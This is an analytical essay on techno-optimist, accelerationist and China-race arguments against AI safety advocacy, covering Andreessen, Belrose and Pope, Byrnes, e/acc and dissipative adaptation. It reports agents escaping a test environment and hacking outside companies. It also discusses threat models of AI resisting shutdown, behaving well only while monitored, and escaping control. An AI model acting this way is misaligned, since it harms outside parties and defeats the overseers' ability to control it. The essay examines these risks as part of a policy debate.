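# Techno-optimist and accelerationist answers to AI safety advocacy, and the argument from competition with China

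## The dispute and the claims in it

AI safety advocates want AI to be tested, regulated by law or developed more slowly, because they think advanced AI might cause mass harm or escape human control. They include researchers, campaign groups and the heads of some AI companies. Since 2022, a group of investors, engineers and officials has argued that the advocates are wrong. Some of these critics think the danger is small, and some think faster progress is good in itself. Others grant that the danger may be real but fear that a country that slows down will lose the lead to a rival, by which they nearly always mean China.

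People move between camps in this dispute, so the arguments are easier to follow than the camps. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a warning about human extinction in 2023. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described him as a leading proponent of AI acceleration and quoted him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

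An AI model of the current kind is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does its tasks well. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, which sit in data centres and draw a great deal of electricity. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that spring but is now far behind the frontier.

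Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can take it back. People on the same side of the safety dispute disagree about this practice. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog that Anthropic did not sign a joint statement praising openness in July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of models that criminals could use for cyber or biological attacks, but added that the company had never called for a ban on open weights.

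Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries. The United States applies them to China. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so they are the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to count or withhold. For this reason, both people who want to slow AI and people who want to outpace China focus on chips.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

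On 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then check. The signatories also asked lawmakers for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

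This request was narrower than many people thought. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter, that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but the pause it called for did not happen.

The second event was a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), many scientists and executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy. Its force came from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of the three best-known laboratories: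 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

A pseudonymous Twitter user had already given the opposition a name in May 2022 by announcing "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement for faster technological development. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, worry about AI had for years been a small research field that rich founders supported much as a financier might support the arts. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, and then the letter and the statement in 2023, it looked like the position of the industry's own leaders, and the accelerationists were reacting to the oddity of technologists fearing their own work. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* says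 the manifesto gave formal shape to a view that executives and e/acc posters already held.

### What safety advocates ask for

AI safety advocates have made requests that range from very mild to very strong. The 2023 letter is still the best known, and critics often argue as if it were the only one.

The mildest proposals are disclosure laws, which require a developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Anthropic backed laws of this kind in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company went no further at first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed statute would probably have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would at least show lawmakers what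 was coming.

By June 2026 he thought that stage was over. He now proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of compute would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Unlike a disclosure requirement, this is a test that developers could fail, and the government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei would confine that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

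Pacing goes further again. It means deliberately slowing the gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). In the passage that appears in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. They left open whether anyone should use those tools. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown, but said that this "does not mean halting model training".

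A pause would halt development of some class of models for some length of time, and a prohibition would go further. In October 2025 a group that included Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agree that it is safe to proceed and the public strongly supports doing so. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, lists 134,015 signatures.

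In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2026) draft a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. States would cap the number of arithmetic operations computers may perform in a training run. Inspectors would verify the caps by tracking chips and checking how owners use them. States would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it later, and they concede that the political will does not exist.

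The differences matter because the objection about China is stronger against some of these proposals than others. A disclosure law doesn't take away chips or stop training runs, so a country could lose its lead by passing one only if compliance slowed its developers noticeably. The objection is strongest against a pause that one country adopts alone. If China signs a treaty and inspectors can catch violations, nobody falls behind, so the dispute over a treaty is about whether China would sign and whether it would cheat. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an investor, calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that each side would have too strong an incentive to break out of the deal and race ahead.

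### Three answers to the advocates

The factual answer is that the danger is small, or that ordinary practice will manage it. On this view, engineers will fix faults as they appear, customers will abandon products that hurt them, and existing law will deal with people who misuse the technology. This is a prediction that events could refute. It was easier to defend in 2023, when its defenders could point out that little had gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported. Defenders can still argue that this was a containable accident, but they can no longer simply point to a lack of serious incidents.

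The answer from values is that faster progress is better, because the gains from technology are so large that delay is harmful. Someone can hold this view and still think AI carries some risk. The e/acc founders have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. According to The New Atlantis, one of them, who posts as Bayeslord, called it "valuable work" and objected only to basing the direction on fear. A person could also be sure that AI will never threaten anyone's life and still want it to arrive slowly, for the sake of people who would lose their jobs.

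The strategic answer is that the danger may be real but a rival's lead would be worse. Aschenbrenner is the clearest case. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he dismisses the "doomers" as naive and the e/accs as "a sham", then asserts both that "America must lead" and that there are "very real safety risks". Amodei, a long-standing advocate of regulation, reaches a similar position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slowing the frontier but rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

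Although both men are optimistic about the risks, neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei gives the factual answer, which requires believing that things will turn out well if developers carry on as usual. Aschenbrenner calls the risks "manageable", but adds that "improvising won't cut it" and expects that the leading country may have to stop and wait for months at a critical moment. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but wants laws that would force every company to make those choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it, which seems fair as a description of the opening of Amodei's essay.

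The strategic answer rests on a comparison of two harms. It holds only if slowing down would lose the country its lead, since merely shortening a long lead may do little damage. The rival must also be willing and able to do something terrible with the advantage, and that harm, weighted by its likelihood, must outweigh the safety gained from the delay. Situational Awareness argues that a country with a two-year lead can use some of that time for safety, while one with a two-month lead has no margin. The same reasoning can therefore support building faster now and slowing down later.

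The three answers are logically independent, but some are difficult to combine. If AI will never be more than a handy chatbot, it is hard to see why losing the lead would be a disaster. Aschenbrenner makes this objection to the e/accs, who in his view deny the risks by denying that AI will become powerful. A critic who gives both the factual and the strategic answer has to believe that AI will be enormously powerful and also fairly easy to control.

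In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find a belief of that kind at the centre of what they call the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first builder of superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The doctrine makes sense only if the builder stays in control, and people who doubt this hold the extinction doctrine. A third group, which holds the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work while the economy and the balance of power remain recognisable. The scheme classifies people by what they predict, so it doesn't cover someone who simply thinks that speed is good.

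Some objections fall outside all three answers. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He also takes seriously the old point that regulators often lack the information to write good rules. When the largest laboratories ask for rules, others suspect regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. These objections are about whether a given measure would work, so a person who believes every warning about AI could still make them.

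### Claims and the evidence that could test them

The strategic answer takes up most of the table below because it contains the most separate claims of fact.

| Claim | Evidence that could test it | Limits of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is small, or ordinary practice will manage it | Incidents and tests involving real systems, above all those of 2026 | Present systems are an uncertain guide to more capable ones |
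| Faster progress is better, even at some risk | Economic calculations of what delay costs | The result depends on how the economist weighs future people and catastrophe |
| China is close enough to take the lead | Measurements of chips, electricity and the gap between models | They capture inputs and today's gap, not what either country will do next |
| Safety rules would cost a country its lead | Comparisons between countries with stricter and looser rules | There are few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways |
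| China is racing for dominance and would use it | Studies of Chinese policy documents and of how the race argument spread | Public texts can hide aims, and governments change their minds |
| Racing is the best reply to a rival who races | Mathematical models of races | They show what follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions hold |

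## Techno-optimist arguments against AI safety advocacy

By the summer of 2023, politicians in Washington had begun to take the warnings about AI seriously. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, thought this was a mistake. He wrote a 7,000-word reply because a "hysterical freakout" had reached the capital, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

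*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) sorts fears about AI into five: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with hateful or false speech, take all the jobs, create crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. He thinks the right remedy for it is existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI.

Andreessen argues that fears of AI unemployment rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. In his account, machines make goods cheaper, and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. He expects the same cycle even if AI replaces all existing labour. This fairly describes past machinery, which always left some work that only people could do, but the argument is weaker for a machine that could also do the new jobs. He later appealed to comparative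 advantage, the principle that even the best producer of everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle implies that people could still trade with far more productive machines, but it doesn't guarantee how much they would earn.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) followed in October and is more of a creed. Andreessen names three sources of growth (population, natural resources and technology) and concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. He wants markets to direct it because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner can collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value, while society gets the rest. That figure describes how sellers and buyers divide a gain, so it is little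 evidence about harm to third parties, which is what safety advocates worry about. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for a long campaign against technology, and he claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives.

a16z still promotes these texts. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a conversation from 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the label "Perennial".

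### Machines have no drives of their own

Andreessen thinks the fear that AI will decide to kill us is a category error, the mistake of giving a thing a property that its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what a number weighs. He reasons that animals want things because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival. AI has no such history, since it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

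Andreessen bases this conceptual argument on his view of what AI and wanting are, without examining how any particular system behaves. He also assumes, without ever defending it, that only evolution can produce goals. Like evolution, training strengthens some behaviour and weakens other behaviour, and developers now use it to produce systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

Safety advocates can answer him without claiming that machines have feelings or are alive. A chess program doesn't care about winning, yet it reliably finds the moves that beat its opponent. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) describes the dangerous case as an AI that pursues an outcome the way a person tries to get out of debt, by planning, inventing tools and looking for unusual routes. Byrnes expects such an AI to escape human control for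 good if it is capable enough and the pursuit is stronger than its habits of obedience. A system that nobody can switch off can reach almost any goal more easily. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

People might build a dangerous AI on purpose, so the fact that people build these systems is not reassuring. Byrnes points out that researchers have tried to build machines that pursue goals since the field began. Someone intent on winning a war or making a fortune may well decide that the best tool is an AI that strongly "wants" the same thing.

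Andreessen's own writing also fits poorly with his comparison of AI to a toaster. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the June essay, observes that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he promises every child a tutor but treats it as mere code when other people worry about it. Jacobs makes this criticism even though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. In the manifesto, Andreessen goes further and calls AI a "universal problem solver", and a machine that can solve any problem needs more oversight than a toaster.

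In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) compares building larger models to making hammers in a factory until one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of an inner life, since developers train these models on human writing, which is full of people talking about themselves. Clark also has a commercial interest in people believing that his company's products are extraordinary. His plainer claim, that developers grow these systems without fully understanding them, matters more here.

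One clear case of a lifeless system working steadily toward something its developers had tried to prevent would refute the idea that only living things can do so. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 come close to such a case. Andreessen could correctly answer that people had given those agents their task, but this changes the question from whether machines can have drives to whether developers can keep them within bounds, which is an empirical question.

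### The predictions of doom cannot be tested

Andreessen asks people who predict catastrophe what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says they mostly answer that nobody can prove catastrophe won't happen. He argues that a claim no observation could count against isn't science, that the prediction of doom is such a claim, and that governments shouldn't restrict a technology because of it.

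Andreessen also argues from history that a panic over AI is little evidence of danger, because electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off what he calls moral panics. He admits that many new technologies have had bad results and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. He recommends an archive of false alarms, but a collection of failed warnings can't show what share of warnings fail. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why the archive leaves those people out.

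The founders of Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, took up the complaint about testing in 2025. Their company builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems learn to do office jobs. Their main target was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The Mechanize founders object that the book relies on analogies instead of evidence, above all the analogy between training and evolution. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away any amount of good behaviour in today's models by saying that the trouble comes later.

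The second complaint has some merit. If a friendly model and a hostile model would both count as confirming a theory, neither should raise anyone's confidence in it. But a prediction can be hard to test and still be true. Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction, so anyone who insists on confirmation first will ignore every warning of that kind.

If untestable claims shouldn't guide policy, some of the optimists' own claims shouldn't either. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. No observation could refute this, because whenever a problem remains unsolved he can say that the right technology hasn't arrived yet. The same is true of his claim that technology will never destroy jobs overall.

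Safety advocates would respond better by breaking the prediction into parts that people can check. Researchers can test whether models pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, whether they behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, and whether they work around attempts to shut them down. Finding such behaviour wouldn't prove that a catastrophe is coming, but repeated failures to find it in more and more capable models ought to make the advocates less worried. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to learn differently from today's language models, and says that if it doesn't, many of the optimists' technical points become plausible. That condition covers only one of his two main reasons for pessimism, and he would still worry that people will fail to use a method of control that works.

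AI safety advocates have a good record so far on the pace of AI progress. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter recalls thinking it ludicrous that AI with general human abilities might arrive by 2047, and now thinks that the safety community was right about the pace, or even too cautious. This record helps the advocates' case less than it seems to, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about what it will do.

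Andreessen's argument depends partly on a view of what makes a claim scientific and partly on the factual claim that safety advocates have offered no tests of their position. The factual claim fails as soon as an advocate names, in advance, a result that would change their mind and then sticks to it. The two sides would still disagree about the burden of proof. Andreessen rejects the precautionary principle, which puts the burden on whoever introduces a new technology, and thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. Safety advocates reply that fire is a poor comparison because no single mistake with it could have wiped out humanity.

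### Developers control AI better than anyone controls people

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, made the optimists' most technical argument in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes, who strongly disagrees with them, quotes the essay at length and praises them for arguing about substance.

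Some techno-optimists compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents and teachers can't see into a child's brain or adjust it, so they rely on rewards, punishments and examples, and most people still turn out reasonably decent. Developers can read and change every weight in an AI. They change the weights with gradient descent, which calculates how each weight contributes to the model's errors and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors.

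Belrose and Pope argue that developers choose everything a model sees during training and can run the same experiment on it thousands of times, wiping its memory after each run, which no psychologist can do with a human subject. A secret plan to murder people would take up some of the model's circuitry, and they expect gradient descent to break that circuitry up and reuse it for something that improves performance. They conclude that even superhuman AI will remain far easier to control than humans are, and that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next.

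Belrose and Pope argue in the essay that a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, is itself a way of controlling an AI. Users regularly find jailbreaks, and most people take them as a sign that AI is hard to control. Belrose and Pope have a point, since the model does what a person tells it to do. But that person is the user, not the developer, and this kind of control is little help to a developer who has promised that the model won't assist with a biological weapon.

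Byrnes disputes several parts of the argument. He says that being able to see a model's weights is very different from understanding them. An aeroplane's designers can usually find out fairly quickly why it pitches left in thin air, but he thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" when "banana" would also have been acceptable. He also denies that upbringing is what makes adults decent. In his view, people are mostly born with the drives that make them sociable, and nobody yet knows how those drives work, so the success of child-rearing is weak evidence that training will succeed.

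Byrnes's main objection to the technical case is that Belrose and Pope generalise from one kind of AI. Today's language models finish training before anyone uses them, and their weights stay fixed while they work on a problem, whereas a human brain changes as it thinks. If future AI also learns continuously, developers may not be able to infer much about a system from experiments they ran on it a few days earlier. Byrnes also doubts that every learning process removes secret plans, because people can hide a desire for years without their brains overwriting it.

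In the comments under Byrnes's essay, Belrose denied that the argument depends on AI resembling a language model. She said it requires only that developers adjust the system's internals directly. If the system keeps learning, they can let it learn in many test environments and observe the results. She added that unstable learning would damage a system's abilities as well as its good behaviour, so pessimists must explain why it would damage good behaviour more, and in ways that nobody would notice in testing. This is a reasonable demand, and Byrnes's examples from human psychology don't fully meet it.

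The claim that each generation controls the next is more vulnerable. Another commenter in the same thread grants that it works if each generation makes sure that its successor shares its aims. But if humans only have monitoring good enough to stop the new models from doing anything terrible while they work, the models might behave well on every task that people can check, then turn on people once the work becomes too difficult to oversee. Until then, the monitoring would seem to have succeeded. A third commenter agrees, and asks Belrose and Pope for more than the feeling that step-by-step engineering should work.

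The comparison with people is also a strange standard for safety. Human societies have never depended on controlling any one person well, because no single person is much stronger than the rest. A machine could be ten times easier to control than a human and still be too dangerous if it were far more powerful and ran in millions of copies. Byrnes also argues that an easy method of control doesn't help if some developers don't bother to use it or think they will win by leaving it out.

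This is the most empirical of the five arguments. Models that kept doing what their developers trained them not to do would be evidence against it, especially if the problem got worse as the models improved. The July 2026 break-out is evidence of this kind, and it counts against the word "easy". It doesn't settle the matter, because Belrose and Pope were making a claim about the methods available to developers, and a company may fail to use the best ones.

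### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983. Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers benefited because the same laws removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen sees the same alliance behind AI safety. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may end the world, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and from free, open-weight models.

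He says the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but by 2023 the same banks were much larger. He concludes that AI regulation will produce a cartel even if the Baptists are right about the danger.

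This argument draws on a serious idea, regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists and lawyers, while each member of the public loses only a little and hardly notices. Regulators also depend on the firms for technical information. A safety rule can help large companies without anyone intending it, because a compliance department that costs every company the same amount is a small expense for a large company but ruinous for one with ten people.

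AI has several of the features that the theory requires. A handful of companies know far more about frontier models than any official does, and in May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable ones. Licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out. But a law can spare small firms by covering only models above a set amount of compute, as Amodei's current proposal would. Large firms also sometimes oppose safety laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, so it probably didn't see the bill as protection from competitors.

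Anyone who suspects capture therefore has to test the theory law by law, checking who asked for each clause and whether small firms leave the market after it takes effect. The banking example includes no such evidence. Large banks might have grown even more without the act, or the act might have made them safer while leaving them large.

Andreessen also attacks the motives of AI safety advocates, which is separate from any argument about how laws turn out. He says that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, that others are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement as a whole is an apocalypse cult. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder published by Point Nine, an investment firm that also backs start-ups, criticises Andreessen for psychoanalysing his opponents instead of answering them.

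Arguments about motives can't show that a claim is false. A smoke alarm salesman may be right that a house is on fire. Motives do affect how much to trust someone's word when there is no other evidence, so they matter more for a chief executive's private impressions than for an experiment that others can repeat. Andreessen partly accepts this. He says that impugning people's motives isn't enough and promises to address their arguments on the merits.

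If people with a stake in the debate deserve suspicion, so does Andreessen. Jacobs notes that Andreessen gets richer if AI succeeds and never examines his own motives. Discounting everyone who is paid would remove most of the participants on both sides without making their arguments any stronger or weaker.

The accusation has nevertheless spread. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has blamed public dislike of AI on a billion-dollar effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the education company deeplearning.ai, says that anti-AI propaganda has moved to the states and supports a federal law to override state limits on AI development. Andreessen accused chief executives of seeking protection, whereas Sacks alleges a campaign to turn the public against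 AI, so evidence for one charge would do little to support the other.

### Central control is more dangerous than wide distribution

Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks whoever decides what it may say or do will have enormous power. He cites social media, where, as he tells it, limits on plainly terrible content grew into a demand to suppress whatever officials and activists disliked. He argues that banning AI would require even more power, because AI is only mathematics and code and anyone can learn to build it. He sees no way to enforce a ban without a world government that watches every computer. He would therefore let open-weight models spread without regulatory barriers and rely on good people using AI to defend against bad people.

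Andreessen's premise about enforcement is half right. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but inspectors could find an operation large enough to train a new frontier model without searching personal computers. Clark wrote in October 2025 that the leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI and would spend hundreds of billions the next. Andreessen contrasts AI with plutonium, which is hard to get, but the infrastructure for training a frontier model is hard to get too.

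The premise about defence holds better in some fields than in others. A company can use AI to find and fix holes in its software before an attacker finds them. A new virus is harder to defend against, because one person may be able to release it in an afternoon, while defenders need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Existing criminal law doesn't close that gap, because punishment comes after the harm and doesn't deter someone willing to die. Byrnes thinks the balance between attack and defence is very uncertain but leans toward pessimism, and he expects some people to let dangerous systems loose whatever the majority does.

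This conflicts with the argument about control. If developers can make AI do exactly what they want, then whoever owns the most AI has the largest and most obedient workforce in history. Pope himself expects AI to concentrate power by default, because large models give rich organisations an advantage and because a government could use cheap, obedient AI to read all of its citizens' messages. Anyone convinced by the control argument should be more worried about concentrated power, and leaving everything to the market doesn't obviously help.

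Regulation could centralise or decentralise AI development, depending on which laboratories it covers. A pause for all the leading laboratories would let smaller ones catch up, while a pause for half of them would help the other half pull ahead. Andreessen's proposals aren't wholly decentralising. He wants the government, the scientific establishment and private firms to work together for American and Western dominance over China, which would put a good deal of AI policy in a few hands.

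Most of this disagreement is empirical, but it also involves a value judgement about which disaster would be worse. If someone caused a catastrophe with a freely available model, and defenders with equally good models couldn't stop it, that would be strong evidence against Andreessen's position, while a government using its safety powers to silence critics would be evidence for it. A country could suffer both, so evidence of one danger doesn't show that the other is small.

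### Normal technology and full automation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the doomers' view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" without wanting anyone to speed up AI development. They count technologies that changed the world, such as electricity and the internet, as normal. Axios treats their view as one of two main camps. The other camp expects AI to be unlike anything before it, and includes both people who look forward to that and people who dread it.

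Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. Methods can advance very quickly while product development and adoption take decades. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, train its staff, change its routines and work out who is liable for errors. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes kill people. This slow pace gives society time to notice problems and respond. They also distinguish capability from power, since a highly capable AI may still have little power if people don't give it any.

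Like Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and worry that attempts to restrict it to a few trusted companies would concentrate power. But their policy is very different. Andreessen wants to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", whereas they would spend money on resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, and would have governments collect better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. They are calm about AI partly because its adoption is slow, which Andreessen wants to change.

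The founders of Mechanize agree with neither. They expect AI to automate the whole economy eventually and think nobody can prevent it, because inventions follow from what is already possible and from the rewards for making them. As evidence, they point to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They think people can choose only whether to hasten automation, and they want to hasten it. But someone worried about safety could accept all of this and still want to delay it. Deciding between the two requires a separate argument about whether delay does more good than harm.

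Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if firms and governments began handing important decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them. Harm that occurs before adoption is a harder problem for their argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside companies in July 2026 did so from inside a test, before cautious customers could decline to use them.

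## Effective accelerationism and defensive accelerationism

Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize want faster AI because they expect people to gain from it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, starts from a claim about physics. Its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023. Verdon, a physicist, had worked on quantum computing at Google and then started a company that designs AI chips.

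Verdon later admitted that his May 2022 announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis. He and his fellow founder, Bayeslord, set out the theory that July in "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets". The movement's name is a parody of effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the research on AI safety.

Verdon says "effective" means finding the actions that do most to expand the scope and scale of civilisation. In practice he wants more energy, more people, settlements in space, free markets and openly shared AI. He thinks "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth". The movement attracted supporters including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In an informal Twitter poll, its supporters split about evenly between left and right, so they were united mostly by opposition to people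 they called "decels", short for decelerationists.

### What e/acc took from Nick Land

According to the Radical Philosophy essay *A Marxist heresy?*, Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" in 2010 for a tendency in philosophy that he disliked, and Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted it in 2013 for a left-wing manifesto. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land, who later became a theorist of the far right, had already developed the version that matters for e/acc.

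Land thinks of capitalism and technology as one self-reinforcing process. Technology makes money, which pays for more technology, and with each round the process depends less on anyone's intentions. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he calls it "inherently nihilistic" because it has no purpose except its own growth, and describes mankind as "its temporary host, not its master". He didn't find this sad. An essay in e-flux quotes him describing the underground dance music of the time as "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor".

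Verdon keeps Land's picture of technology and markets as a single process that drives itself, along with his suspicion of anyone who tries to steer it. He drops the nihilism and promises human flourishing and a civilisation spread across the stars, where Land promised nobody anything. This makes e/acc much easier to like, but it also means Verdon has to show, as Land never had to, that what is good for the process is good for people.

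### The argument from physics

Verdon's argument has five steps:

1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to form structures that dissipate more energy, meaning that they turn more useful energy into waste heat.
2. Life is a structure of this kind, and intelligence evolved because intelligent creatures are better at finding and using energy.
3. Companies, markets and AI are further structures of this kind, and better ones.
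4. A growing civilisation that uses more and more energy is therefore following the "will of the universe".
5. We should help it along.

Effective accelerationists measure success by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use all the energy available on their planet, then all the output of their star, then all the energy of their galaxy. Humanity is far from even the first level, since the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 10,000 times the power that people now use.

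The first step, the idea that matter organises itself to raise entropy (roughly, disorder) faster, comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who was at MIT when he developed it. It's easy to confuse with the second law of thermodynamics, which is as well established as anything in science but is only that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease.

England has a mathematical result and a hypothesis. The result, from 2013, is a minimum for the heat that anything must release when it copies itself:

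q/T + Δs ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat released into surroundings at temperature T, Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, g is the rate at which the replicator grows, δ is the rate at which it falls apart, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A replicator that grows fast and rarely falls apart must release more heat or increase its internal entropy more. But this minimum doesn't show that replicators develop in order to produce heat or entropy, just as the minimum fuel a car needs to cross a country doesn't show that cars develop in order to burn fuel.

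The hypothesis, which England calls dissipative adaptation, goes further. Particles that an outside force keeps pushing will sometimes absorb enough energy to jump into a new arrangement, then lose that energy as heat. Without the energy they can't easily jump back, so over time they may collect in arrangements reached by absorbing and releasing a lot of energy. This happens in some simulations, but it depends on the force and the particles. In 2021 England and colleagues reported experiments in which a group of small robots that flapped their arms tended to settle into arrangements where the flapping jostled the group least, which is not the same as a tendency toward the most dissipation.

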